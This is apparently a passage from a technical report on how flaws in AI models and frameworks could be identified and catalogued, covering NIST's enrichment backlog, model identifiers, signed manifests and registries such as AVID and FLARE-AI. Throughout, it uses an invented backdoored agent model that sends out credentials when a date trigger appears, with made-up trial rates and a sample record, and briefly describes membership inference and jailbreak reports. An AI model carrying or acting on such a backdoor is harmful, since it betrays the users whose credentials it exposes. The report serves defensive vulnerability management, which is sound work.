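If the retailer discovers the hostile code in the model, its ordinary malware procedures should still apply, and a general legal duty to protect customers' data does not depend on CVE IDs. But someone has to discover the code first, whereas a routine scan finds a PyTorch flaw with a CVE ID.

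### What NIST no longer adds

Records for AI frameworks have also become less dependable. Some scanners find them by Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) names, the standardised product names that NIST adds.

NIST had been struggling to keep up for more than two years, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). NIST's notice of 15 April reports that it enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but that submissions in the first three months of 2026 were almost a third higher than in the same period of 2025. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference the same day that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

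Since then, NIST has labelled any CVE outside its priority groups "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". It also moved its backlog of CVEs published before 1 March 2026 into the unscheduled category.

Whether NIST prioritizes an AI framework's CVE records for enrichment depends mainly on who uses the framework. Software used by the federal government has priority, and PyTorch is popular enough that it probably qualifies. A smaller library such as Flair may not. HiddenLayer disclosed CVE-2026-3071 in Flair shortly before the 1 March cut-off. If NIST had not enriched that record by mid-April, it would have put it in the unscheduled group unless Flair met one of the priority criteria.

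The record would still exist, with the product and versions that HiddenLayer supplied. A scanner that uses OSV, which lists Python packages by name, could still match the record to the retailer's copy of Flair. A scanner that relies only on CPE names from NIST might find nothing. Its F(c) would then be empty even though a published record covers the installed version, and the retailer could not tell that result from a clean one. A specialist quoted in Security Magazine expects the change to particularly affect tools with a fixed dependence on NVD data.

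It is unclear how many framework records have lost their enrichment in this way. Four days after the change, Vulners (2026) estimated that a quarter of recent CVEs arrived unscheduled, but that figure covers all software, not just AI frameworks. Vulners also has an interest in the problem because it offers its own product data to fill the gap.

NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the CNA has already supplied one. A flaw like EchoLeak, which Microsoft and the NVD's analysts scored differently, would normally have only the CNA's score today. If the CNA gives no score and NIST does not schedule the record, a policy that sets deadlines by severity has no score to base them on.

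Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular CVE, so companies that depend on a neglected framework have a remedy. That does not help with a model, because NIST can only enrich existing records.

### Findings that never close

Filling the empty rows with CVE Records for models could make inventories less useful. Suppose CNAs assigned three CVE IDs to the retailer's base model, each for a way of wording a review that makes the model misjudge it, and nobody knew how to repair the model. Every scan would return the same three findings, even after the retailer upgraded PyTorch or replaced Flair. If the scores were critical, the retailer would be in permanent breach of its own policy after 14 days.

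The problem grows with the number of models. A company with 40 models and three such records for each would have 120 findings it could not close. A new loader flaw that it could fix in an afternoon would be the 121st finding on the list. Sorting by severity might not put the loader flaw first, because Spring and colleagues expected most flaws in trained models to score above 9.0.

Some of the warnings would also be pointless. If every model in the study by Nguyen and colleagues had a CVE Record, the 350 repositories that mention Hugging Face's test model, about 7% of those studied, would get a warning about it.

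Suppliers can reduce this noise with VEX, a format for stating whether a known vulnerability affects a particular product. The supplier of an application that opens model files only with a safe loader could state that hostile code in those files does not affect it. VEX would help less with the misjudged reviews, since any application that gives the model strangers' reviews is affected. Radanliev and colleagues also cite research that found too few tools could read and act on such statements.

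The objection is much weaker when users can do something about the flaw. The retailer can close the finding by deleting the malicious derivative the day it learns of it. A company running a backdoored release can go back to the previous one. These findings would close as they do for ordinary software, even though nobody had repaired the weights.

For flaws that users can do nothing about, a scanner could print "not assessed" beside any component that doesn't appear in a vulnerability record. This would require no CVE ID, severity score or deadline. Almost every model would currently get the label, so it wouldn't help the retailer choose between models, and staff might soon stop noticing it. But the label would be harder to mistake for a clean result than a count of zero vulnerabilities.

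## How to identify one exact model

A scanner must identify a model before it can report anything about it, even "not assessed". An artifact identifier is a name or number for one model file or release, while a flaw identifier, such as a CVE ID, is a number for one fault. To match flaws to models automatically, a scanner compares the artifact identifier in a company's inventory with the one in the vulnerability record.

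Suppose a CNA publishes a record about a backdoor in "the DistilBERT review classifier", and a retailer's inventory lists a file called model.bin. Both could accurately describe the same model, but no program could match them. Assigning CVE identifiers to flaws in models will therefore achieve little until suppliers, CNAs and scanner makers identify models in the same way.

CISA's *Software Identification Ecosystem Option Analysis* (2023) distinguishes defined identifiers, which somebody assigns, from inherent identifiers, which anyone can compute from the file, and a model can have both.

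### Four ways to identify DistilBERT

DistilBERT is a small language model from Hugging Face's researchers. Its best-known release, distilbert-base-uncased, has about 67 million weights. The labels on its Hugging Face page include PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX, Rust and safetensors, because one repository offers the model in several formats. The table shows four kinds of identifier for this release. The CPE name only illustrates the syntax, and the revision number 12040ac is shortened from 40 digits.

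| Method | Syntax | For DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| CPE name | `cpe:2.3:part:vendor:product:version`, then seven more fields | `cpe:2.3:a:distilbert:distilbert-base-uncased:12040ac:*:*:*:*:*:*:*` |
| Package URL | `pkg:type/namespace/name@version?qualifiers#subpath` | `pkg:huggingface/distilbert/distilbert-base-uncased@12040ac` |
| Digest | `sha256:` and 64 hexadecimal digits | One digest for each file, such as model.safetensors |
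| Signed manifest | A list of file names and digests, with a signature | One list for the whole release, signed by its publisher |

NIST adds CPE names to some CVE Records. In a CPE name, the field after the version of the standard is "a" for an application, "o" for an operating system or "h" for hardware. There is no letter for a model, so a CNA would presumably use "a".

The supplier and version are harder to choose. The supplier could be Hugging Face or "distilbert", the account that holds the repository. The version could be a revision number, but Microsoft's catalogue page for *distilbert-base-uncased* lists its copy as "Version: 14". Two careful people could therefore write different CPE names for the same model. A central dictionary can settle such questions, but CISA already thought in 2023 that CPE names needed to be produced in a more distributed way to keep up with software. The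 two million models on Hugging Face would add greatly to that work.

A **package URL**, or purl, needs no central dictionary because its author builds it from where the package is published. Ecma International's *Package-URL specification* (*ECMA 427*, 2025) defines the syntax. Package URL's *PURL TYPES* defines a type for Hugging Face, in which the namespace is the account, the name is the repository, and the version is the Git commit hash, a number that the version-control system Git computes for each saved revision.

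One model can have two package URLs. The example in the type definition, `pkg:huggingface/distilbert-base-uncased@043235d6088ecd3dd5fb5ca3592b6913fd516027`, has no namespace, but Hugging Face now lists the model under the distilbert account, so another URL for it could include `distilbert` as the namespace. A scanner that compared the two URLs as plain text would treat them as different models.

A **digest** is a short fingerprint of a file. Running SHA-256 on the same file always gives the same 64 hexadecimal digits, and changing a single bit of the file gives a different result. Attackers can make two files with the same MD5 digest, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256. A digest covers only one file, so a model's configuration and other supporting files need their own digests.

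A **signed manifest** covers the whole set. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which also maintains the MAL reports on malicious packages, has a model-signing project that works this way. The publisher's tool computes a digest for every file, writes the names and digests into a manifest, and signs it:

$$M = \{(\text{name}_i,\, H(\text{file}_i))\}, \qquad \sigma = \text{Sign}_k(M)$$

Here H is the digest method and k is the publisher's secret key. The signature σ goes in a separate file, so the model's files don't change and frameworks can still load them. A user's tool recomputes the digests, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. The publisher can also sign through Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an account instead of a long-lived key.

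OpenSSF (2023) thought a single software identifier was unlikely to serve every purpose and expected some uses to need a combination. The case for combining identifiers is stronger for models because people freely copy, convert and retrain them.

### One model in five forms

Suppose DistilBERT's weights start out in a PyTorch pickle file. Somebody saves them as safetensors, splits that copy into three parts (shards), quantises it, and finally fine-tunes the result to classify reviews. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, for example by rounding it to the nearest multiple of a step s:

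$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s)$$

Rounding to the nearest 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1234 to 0.12. At four bytes per weight, DistilBERT takes up about 268 megabytes, so it can be stored in one file, but developers often split larger models into several.

| Form | Repository name | Revision in the package URL | File digests | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pickle file | distilbert-base-uncased | First revision | One | Original |
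| Safetensors copy | Same | New | One more; the original's stays the same | Same |
| Three shards | Same | New | Three new ones | Same |
| Quantised | Usually new | New | New | Rounded |
| Fine-tuned | New | New | New | Retrained |

The publisher would also have to sign a new manifest at each step. Two of these steps have happened. Hugging Face added a safetensors copy to the repository, and Hugging Face's *DistilBERT release* collection includes a fine-tuned derivative with its own name, distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english.

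A model file's digest can change even when the weights do not. A company that searches its servers for the digest of a pickle file will find every identical copy but miss the same weights saved in safetensors format. An attacker can evade such a search by changing one byte of a malicious file's metadata before uploading it again.

A repository name has the opposite problem. It is the same for the first three forms, so a warning that uses the name will reach everyone who has any of them. But it does not distinguish the pickle file, which could contain hostile code, from the safetensors copy beside it. Adding the revision does not help, because a single revision contains both files. A user raised this on GitHub and suggested adding a qualifier for the format. The general purl syntax already allows a path within a package, so adding `#pytorch_model.bin` at the end might identify the file, but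 the Hugging Face type definition gives no example of this and scanners might ignore it.

A revision can also change for reasons unrelated to security. The versions on Protect AI's *distilbert / distilbert-base-uncased* page include edits to the README file and a minor grammar correction. Git gives each of these changes a new hash, just as it would for new weights.

### Which changes matter for which flaw

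Suppose the original pickle file contains hostile code and its weights contain a backdoor. DistilBERT is not a chat model, so the last column of the table describes a hypothetical chat model that goes through the same steps.

| Form | Hostile code | Backdoor | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors copy | Gone from the copy, still in the original | Same | Same |
| Three shards | Gone | Same | Same |
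| Quantised | Gone | Probably survives, but needs a test | May work more or less often |
| Fine-tuned | Gone | May weaken, persist or grow stronger | May change a great deal |

For hostile code, a file's digest is the right identifier. It finds the dangerous file without raising an alarm about the safetensors copy.

For a backdoor, the same digest is too narrow, because a warning should cover all three forms with identical weights. A tool could instead compute a digest of the weights themselves, by putting the arrays in a fixed order and hashing their names, shapes and values. The pickle file, the safetensors copy and the shards would then share an identifier. The tool's designers would need to agree on rules for frameworks that name or arrange the same arrays differently. CISA expected a similar difficulty with OmniBOR, a scheme for inherent software identifiers, where the biggest challenge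 was fitting identifiers to artifacts of different sizes.

An ordinary digest can't link a quantised or fine-tuned model to the original, because the weights have changed. A company would need a record of which model each one was derived from. That record would only identify which models to test, since further training has unpredictable effects on a backdoor.

A jailbreak can depend on a model's supporting files as well as its weights. DistilBERT's revision 12040ac corrected the configuration of its tokenizer, which converts text into numbers. Such a change can alter a model's output without changing the weights. A CNA that described a jailbreak would therefore need to identify the supporting files too, and a manifest does this better than a digest of the weights.

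### Why version ranges do not carry over to hashes

The CVE Program's documentation of its record format treats a version v as inside a range of affected versions if

$$a \le v < b$$

where a is the first version in the range and b is the first one after it. A record can also include the upper limit. Either way, the scanner has to know which of two versions comes first. For PyTorch this is easy, because 2.5.1 comes before 2.6.0.

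Commit hashes don't indicate which revision of a model is newer. DistilBERT's revision f8354bc is older than 12040ac, but a program that sorted the two hashes as text would put the newer one first. A purl doesn't indicate the order either, because Ecma International's standard describes its version as "a plain and opaque string".

Git stores the order of commits, and a CVE Record can include the repository's address so that a tool can work out a range from this history. That could work for a model on Hugging Face as long as the repository remains available, but it would not cover copies elsewhere with a different history. Hugging Face also offers storage buckets without revisions or commits, according to documentation from the Apache Software Foundation, so a model stored in one has no commit hash.

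SHA-256 digests of files have no history to consult. A scanner can only check whether a file's digest v is on a list:

$$v \in \{d_1, d_2, \dots, d_n\}$$

A range such as "2.5.1 and earlier" covers old releases that the CNA never looked at individually, but a list of digests covers only the files that somebody has found and added. The CNA would therefore have to update the record for every new shard or conversion.

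### What CVE Record Format 5.2.0 changed

Before version 5.2.0 of the CVE Record format, a CNA could identify an affected product by its supplier and name, or by a package collection and the package's name within it. It could also add CPE names.

Version 5.2.0 came into use on 29 October 2025. According to the CVE Program, it added a packageURL field to the entries for affected products and stopped CNAs from adding their own fields to these entries.

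CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025) give three conditions for the new field. It is optional, it must accompany one of the existing kinds of identifier, and the package URL cannot contain a version. Hugging Face has a defined purl type, and none of these conditions excludes it, so a package URL for a model appears to be valid in a CVE Record as long as it leaves out the revision. The revision goes in the list of versions instead. For an invented flaw that the tokenizer correction removed, the entry might look like this:

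```
{
  "vendor": "distilbert",
  "product": "distilbert-base-uncased",
  "packageURL": "pkg:huggingface/distilbert/distilbert-base-uncased",
  "defaultStatus": "unknown",
  "versions": [
    { "version": "f8354bc", "status": "affected" },
    { "version": "12040ac", "status": "unaffected" }
  ]
}
```

A real entry should use the full hashes. The default status of "unknown" applies to every revision the CNA has not listed, including the two between these.

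The CVE record format's documentation describes no field for a file's digest, and since version 5.2.0 a CNA cannot add its own to the product entry. A CNA could put a SHA-256 digest in the version field, which accepts up to 1,024 characters of free text. But a scanner would then have to recognise the text as a digest and hash the files it scans to find a match, which ordinary version matching does not involve.

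The new packageURL field removes a technical obstacle to naming models, although a CNA still has to decide that a flaw is a vulnerability. CNAs may also take time to adopt the field. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco, who tracks the completeness of CVE Records, told the workshop that over 85% of CNAs provide full severity scores and weakness types but that they provide software identifiers less often. Jay Jacobs of Empirical Security complained that the format already had several valid places to identify software, which made the data harder to extract. The packageURL field adds another. It should still help most where NIST no longer adds CPE names, because the CNA can supply the package URL itself.

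### What a signature proves

A valid signature on a manifest shows that someone with the signing key approved an exact set of files and that nobody has changed them since. If an intruder replaced a model for one night, a company could check the signature to identify infected copies, even if it didn't know when it had downloaded them.

A developer can unknowingly sign backdoored weights, so a valid signature does not show that a model is free of flaws. An attacker can also open an account with a name similar to the developer's and sign a malicious model with his own key, and the signature check will succeed. Users therefore need to know whose key to expect. Even then, anyone who steals that key can use it to sign any model.

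A model's signature does not carry over to its derivatives. Whoever quantises DistilBERT has to sign the new files, and that signature does not show that they started from the genuine weights. Users have to trust the signer on this unless somebody else observed the conversion.

### AIBoMGen

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman et al., 2026) addresses this problem for training by having a separate platform observe the process. The paper contrasts this approach with ALOHA, which compiles an AIBOM for a Hugging Face model from its published metadata. Because ALOHA runs after training, it cannot detect whether a developer has uploaded different weights from the ones described.

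On AIBoMGen, the developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings such as the number of passes through the data. The platform then:

1. trains the model in an isolated container;
2. computes SHA-256 digests of the inputs and outputs, including the dataset and the trained model;
3. links them in a signed record, using a supply chain framework called in-toto;
4. writes an AIBOM in CycloneDX format and signs that too.

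Anyone with the platform's public key can check the AI bill of materials (AIBOM) and compare a downloaded model with the recorded digest. Developers cannot run their own code on the platform, because that code could falsify the record. The prototype supports only classification and regression in TensorFlow, which would rule out most current work on language models.

Vandendriessche and colleagues measured the extra time on a machine with a consumer graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 3060:

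| Passes through the data | Training time | Time to generate the AIBOM | AIBOM's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.1 s | 0.39 s | 2.9% |
| 25 | 58.5 s | 0.39 s | 0.7% |
| 100 | 230.8 s | 0.38 s | 0.2% |

The team calls the overhead negligible, and for these jobs it was. But extra passes do not make the files bigger, so the AIBOM time was unlikely to rise. Computing digests takes longer for larger files, and the timings do not show how much longer it would take for a 16-gigabyte model. When the team measured storage, it varied the sizes of datasets and models, and the AIBOM stayed small compared with both.

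They also report that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to any recorded file, as expected from comparing SHA-256 digests. The threat evaluation describes possible attacks and defences but gives no detection rates, so it provides less evidence about attacks on the platform itself, such as code that escapes its container.

Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that a valid but poisoned dataset passes all of AIBoMGen's checks. If someone later discovered the poisoning, they could use the dataset's digest in the AIBOMs to find every model the platform had trained on it, much as TAIBOM's links connect a flawed framework to the models trained with it. However, AIBoMGen does not yet link a base model's AIBOM to those of its derivatives. The researchers leave that to future work, so for now someone would have to trace a chain of fine-tuned models by hand.

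### Hosted models that change behind one name

Customers of a hosted model do not have the weight files, so they cannot compute a digest or check a manifest. They usually have only a name, and the provider can replace the weights without changing the name.

Software containers have a similar problem because a publisher can move a tag such as "latest" from one image to another. Package URL's definition for Docker images therefore recommends a SHA-256 identifier over a tag. A hosted model's name works like a tag, but the customer has no fixed identifier to use instead.

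Some providers offer dated model names and promise not to change the model behind each one. A CVE Record could list these names as versions, though customers would have to trust the provider to keep that promise. A provider could also publish a digest of the new weights whenever it changed them. Customers could not verify the digest without the files, but they would learn that the weights had changed, and an auditor with access to the weights could check the digest later.

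Customers can look for changes by sending the same 200 questions every week. If the answers shift noticeably, the provider has probably changed something, though it could be a filter or an instruction rather than the weights. Stable answers are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a new backdoor would probably not show up unless a question contained its trigger.

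## Proposals for numbering flaws in models

Even after a company identifies exactly which model it has, someone must assign identifiers to the model's flaws. One proposal would extend CVE so that CNAs routinely name models as affected products. Others would use a separate registry for AI flaws, the databases of companies that scan models, or a reporting system that accepts all AI flaws, not only security flaws.

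The backdoored agent model is a useful test of these proposals. Version 2.1 sends out credentials when the date is in 2026, but version 2.0 does not. Suppose an outside researcher discovers this and wants to warn everyone who runs version 2.1.

### Extending CVE to models

Under CVE, the researcher would take the trigger and her test results to the developer or to a CNA. If the CNA accepted the evidence, it would publish a record that names the model as the affected product and lists version 2.1. The program already has rules for how many IDs to assign and a process for disputes. The CNA could add a package URL so that a scanner could match the record to a company's inventory.

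Palo Alto Networks argues that new AI standards will be accepted fastest if they build on infrastructure that security teams already use. This is plausible, because scanners already read CVE Records, while the operators of a new registry would have to persuade scanner makers to read theirs. But the company seems to overstate how far CVE would have to change, since the current rules let a CNA assign an ID to a backdoor in a genuine release such as version 2.1. The program would need new rules mainly for models that were malicious from the start, and perhaps for poisoned datasets.

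CNAs have rarely used this option. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts only two CVEs related to machine learning. That count must exclude AI frameworks, which have dozens, so it presumably covers only attacks on models themselves.

CNAs also lack an agreed test for when a model's behaviour is a vulnerability. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a study from the research institute RAND, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) examined generative AI systems component by component and identified 31 classes of vulnerability. They recommend clear criteria for cataloguing AI weaknesses and fitting them into existing vulnerability management. Their classes could help a CNA describe a flaw, but each is closer to a CWE entry than to a CVE ID. For example, unverified training data is a general weakness, and the backdoor in version 2.1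 is one possible result of it.

### AI-CVE IDs

Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024), in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, propose a separate Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Database (AIVD). Organisations modelled on CNAs would receive reports, verify them by replication or controlled testing, and assign each flaw an "AI-CVE ID". The researchers argue that CVE and the NVD are designed for static flaws in code and do not account for flaws that come from training data or a model's behaviour. This argument is weak as a claim about the CVE rules, which forbid CNAs to decide whether to assign an ID solely by type of technology, but more convincing as a claim about what CVE Records usually contain.

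An AI-CVE record would have 15 fields:

| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| Identify the flaw | AI-CVE ID, description, references |
| Identify what has the flaw | AI model details, affected software and products, vendor |
| Explain it | Weakness type, root cause, exploitability |
| Judge how much it matters | Impact, severity scores |
| Respond to it | Mitigation, status |
| Trace the report | Report date, reported by |

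The weakness type would come from a new catalogue, AI-CWE, with four main classes: validation that lets malicious samples through, data handling with too little filtering, learning algorithms that crafted inputs can mislead, and missing privacy safeguards. A backdoor from poisoned data could fit any of the first three, so two assigners could easily classify it differently.

Fazelnia and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a record numbered 2024-1234. It describes membership inference, an attack that reveals whether a particular piece of data was in a model's training set. The attacker first trains several "shadow models" that imitate the target. Because the attacker chose their training data, he knows which examples each one was trained on. He uses the shadow models' outputs to train another model to distinguish those examples from others, then applies that model to the target's outputs.

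The record shows how difficult it is to identify the affected model. It lists Google Prediction API and Amazon ML together as the affected system, Google and Amazon as the vendors, but Facebook as the model's creator. The version is "2017". The record also has CPE names such as `2024/google/cloud/ModelV01`, which do not follow the CPE syntax, so a scanner that reads CPE names could not use them. None of the 15 fields is specifically for a package URL or a file digest.

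The example also gives some support to NVIDIA's argument for assigning CVEs to applications. Two of the three recommended mitigations, having the service return only its most likely answers and having it round its scores, don't change the weights. The third, differential privacy, adds controlled noise during training.

Fazelnia and colleagues rate the flaw's severity at 9.0 out of 10, but they write that AI needs new severity metrics and that developing them requires further research. The 9.0 is therefore best read as an illustration. They suggest reassessing scores periodically as models change, which would add work for whoever maintained the records.

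The paper reports no working database that assigns AI-CVE IDs. If one were built, the number format could cause confusion, because a reader who saw "2024-1234" might look up CVE-2024-1234 and find an unrelated flaw.

### AVID

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which is separate from AIVD, is already running. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US non-profit, maintains it.

AVID assigns vulnerability numbers, marked with a V, to recurring failures and report numbers, marked with an R, to single documented occurrences. For example, AVID-2022-V001 identifies gender bias in the language model bert-base-uncased. Two reports, AVID-2022-R0001 and AVID-2022-R0002, describe measurements of this bias in different contexts with different datasets. AVID's scope is wider than CVE's, since gender bias would rarely qualify for a CVE ID.

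This structure would suit the agent model well. One V number could identify the backdoor, and each test of the original or a derivative could have its own R number. But AVID has paused new V numbers. Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that the community has not yet agreed on a definition of an AI vulnerability. The same update added 277 reports and narrowed the database to general-purpose AI systems and the tools and applications around them. The researcher could therefore get an R number for her report, but not a V number for later reports to share.

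The list of reports in AVID's *Database* shows what the numbers cover in practice. The first 174 entries for 2026 fall into three groups:

| Entries | What they record |
|---|---|
| R0001 to R0058 | Flaws that already have CVE IDs, mostly in AI software |
| R0059 to R0124 | Jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of them tried on several models |
| R0125 to R0174 | Tests of one model, Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, with one entry per test |

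These entries do not count flaws in a consistent way. A jailbreak of several models gets one number, while the Kimi model alone has fifty. Somebody tested Kimi with garak, a scanner that tries many known attacks on a language model, and AVID gave each test its own entry. Fifteen of the tests involve different ways of encoding text, such as Morse code and Braille, and a CNA might well treat those as one flaw. The titles show that somebody ran each test, but not whether the model failed it. Counting entries would therefore be a poor way to compare the security of two models.

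AVID's scale of evidence is more useful. An Issue rests on one or a few samples, and an Advisory rests on a qualitative evaluation of several incidents. A Measurement includes data and a metric. A Detection is a Measurement judged critical by a threshold or statistical test. A CNA would need such a threshold to decide whether a jailbreak makes a model "affected", but none of the 174 entries is a Detection.

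AVID's *auxiliary classes* list the affected artifacts by name and type. A scanner could look up a model by name, but it would miss a renamed copy. It could also confuse version 2.1 with version 2.0 if the reporter entered only the model's name.

AVID has also added a tool that drafts a report from a single web address, because early submitters disliked filling in the long form. The tool could increase coverage quickly, but a report drafted from a news article is no better as evidence than the article, and two articles about one flaw could lead to two reports.

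### What an Insights DB code identifies

Protect AI's scanner looks for flaws on Hugging Face, so the company does not have to wait for researchers to submit them to Insights DB. By April 2025 the database held 4 million scans covering 1.4 million repositories, according to Nguyen and colleagues. A registry that depends on people filling in forms is unlikely to match that coverage.

Its codes appear to identify types of threat, not individual findings. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Protect AI knowledge base that explains the threats, which they sort into deserialisation, backdoor and runtime. They identify the flagged models separately, by repository name. If so, a thousand unrelated pickle files that could run code during loading might all share one code. The codes would then be more like CWE numbers than CVE IDs, and a company would need to add the model's name and revision to identify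 a single finding.

The agent model would probably have no entry, because the "backdoor" category covers changes to a model's architecture, not poisoned training data.

Protect AI's flags require less evidence than the researcher's report, since an automated result is enough and nobody has to reproduce an attack. Model-file scanners can also have flaws, as four AVID entries show. They restate CVE IDs for picklescan, another scanner, which attackers could bypass in two cases and crash in the other two. A publisher who disputes a flag presumably has to persuade Protect AI, because no outside body like a CVE Root supervises the database.

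This route's main strength is in matching entries to models. The entries use exact repository names, and Hugging Face shows Protect AI's results on its site, so a developer can see a warning without an AIBOM. Someone who gets a copy of the model elsewhere is less likely to see the warning.

### FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues address an earlier step, reporting, because people who find AI flaws often do not know where to send them. They compared 12 reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and AVID. The systems required from 4 to about 20 fields, and only three allowed anonymous reports. After consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, they built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form.

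FLARE-AI defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy. This closely resembles the second half of the CVE definition, except that the policy can concern safety or other undesirable effects as well as security. FLARE-AI would therefore cover a jailbreak that OpenAI's CVE policy excludes.

The form works in four stages:

1. It asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal.
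2. It uses the other two answers to choose the remaining questions. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30.
3. It produces a machine-readable report, which the reporter can download without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server.
4. It suggests recipients according to the affected system and the type of flaw, and sends them the report if the reporter agrees.

The researcher could use FLARE-AI to notify the agent model's developer, CERT/CC and AVID at once. The team also designed its reports to convert into formats that suit the CVE process, so FLARE-AI could supply CNAs with cases instead of competing with them.

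But FLARE-AI assigns identifiers to reports rather than flaws, so two researchers who independently found the backdoor would create two identifiers. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports by default, so the recipients would have to recognise that both reports described the same flaw.

The sample report published with FLARE-AI also names the wrong model in a precise field. It describes an attack that recovered part of the weights of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, but lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system. Automatic routing would still work because all three models belong to OpenAI, but a program that matched the report to a company's inventory would flag the wrong model.

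So far, the team has evaluated how easy the form is to use. Security researchers tested prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier, and the team then fixed problems such as ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options. Longpre and colleagues leave measuring whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or helps recipients respond faster to future work, along with flaws that spread through fine-tuning, which would matter for derivatives of version 2.1. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to FLARE-AI, but that does not show how many reports they will receive or act on.

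### Sharing centres and industry groups

Palo Alto Networks, a vendor, also supports an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) linked to existing vulnerability systems such as CVE. The idea of the centre comes from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended it to share information about AI threats across US critical infrastructure.

A centre like this could pass on a warning about version 2.1 before a CNA had finished testing the trigger. Its members would still need a common name for the flaw, and Palo Alto Networks does not propose record fields or specify who would assign numbers. A sharing centre could therefore complement a numbering scheme but not replace it.

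The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* describes another proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Its contributors include Cisco, Hugging Face and NVIDIA. Organisations would confidentially share lessons from AI security incidents and near misses, and the group would turn them into guidance. Confidentiality should make companies more willing to admit mistakes. But a retailer checking its models needs a public entry to search for, and guidance based on confidential reports might not name the affected release.

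The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) has a GitHub issue titled "Standardizing Model Vulnerabilities" in its workstream on AI supply chains, but the issue is an item for discussion, not an adopted standard. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks* (2025) announces two documents that CoSAI released that November, a guide to signing machine learning artifacts and a framework for responding to AI incidents. Signing could help users confirm which version of a model they have, and the framework could help them respond to stolen credentials, but neither use requires numbering a backdoor in the model.

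### How the schemes compare

| | CVE for models | AI-CVE | AVID | Insights DB | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the number identifies | One flaw in named products | One flaw in an AI system | One documented occurrence; V numbers for recurring failures are on hold | Probably a type of threat | One report |
| Who assigns it | A CNA | Proposed AI numbering authorities | AVID | Protect AI | The software |
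| Evidence | Reasonable evidence of a vulnerability | Replication or controlled testing | Anything from one sample to a statistical test | A scanner's result | The reporter's account |
| Duplicates and disputes | Counting rules, a dispute process and Roots | Left open | Several reports can cover one flaw | The vendor decides | Left to the recipients |
| Can a scanner match it to a model? | Yes, if the CNA supplies a suitable identifier | Not from the example record | By name | Yes, for models on Hugging Face | Only if the reporter names the right model |
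| Use for models | Very little | None reported | Active | Active | A demonstration, with commitments from recipients |

CVE has the best procedures but few entries for models. AVID and Insights DB have many entries, but neither assigns a number that identifies one flaw across several reports. Some of the schemes could be used together, with a researcher reporting through FLARE-AI, a CNA assigning the CVE ID, and AVID holding the test results.

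### A sample record

This invented record for the agent model includes what a user would need in order to act. The revision and digest are shortened.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Flaw identifier | EXAMPLE-2026-0001 |
| Artifact identifier | `pkg:huggingface/example-lab/agent`, version 2.1, revision 7c1e04…; SHA-256 digest of the weights 9f3b62… |
| Behaviour | Makes an extra tool call that sends out credentials |
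| Trigger class | A date in the prompt; the CNA and the developer hold the exact condition |
| Reproduction rate | 194 of 200 trials with the trigger; 0 of 200 without it; 0 of 200 with the trigger on version 2.0 |
| Confirmed by | The reporter and the CNA, in separate tests |
| Known derivatives | Quantised copy: affected, 188 of 200 trials. Customer service version: affected, 9 of 200. Legal version: unknown, 0 of 30 |
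| Remedy | Delete version 2.1 or return to version 2.0, and replace any credentials the agent could reach |
| Status | Confirmed; the developer has withdrawn the release; no repaired weights yet |
| Other identifiers | CVE ID, AVID report number and any others |

Publishing the trigger class helps users judge their exposure without revealing the trigger. This hides a secret phrase better than a date, because anyone who knows the trigger is a date can test likely dates.

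The number of trials matters as much as the rate. The trigger worked in 97% of trials, and with 200 trials the true rate is probably between about 94% and 99%. When a test finds nothing, the number of trials determines what it can rule out. If a trigger works at a rate r, the chance that n independent trials all fail to activate the backdoor is

$$(1-r)^n$$

The chance that all n trials miss a backdoor with rate r falls to 5% when r is roughly 3/n. Two hundred misses therefore make a rate above 1.5% unlikely, while thirty make only a rate above about 10% unlikely. If the legal version has the same 4.5% rate as the customer service version, thirty trials would miss the backdoor about a quarter of the time, which is why the record marks that version as "unknown" and not "unaffected".

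Most of this could go in an ordinary CVE Record. The description could cover the behaviour and trigger class, and the affected entries could list the derivatives. The trial counts and digest have no fields of their own, so the CNA would have to put them in free text or a linked report. A linked report could also include the trials' prompts and settings, which other testers would need because changing them could change the rate.

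### One flaw with several numbers

The backdoor could get a CVE ID, an AVID report number, a FLARE-AI identifier and, if the proposed registry existed, an AI-CVE ID. Having several identifiers does little harm if each record lists the others. OSV already connects advisories from different sources this way, and AVID puts the CVE ID in the title when it restates an existing CVE record.

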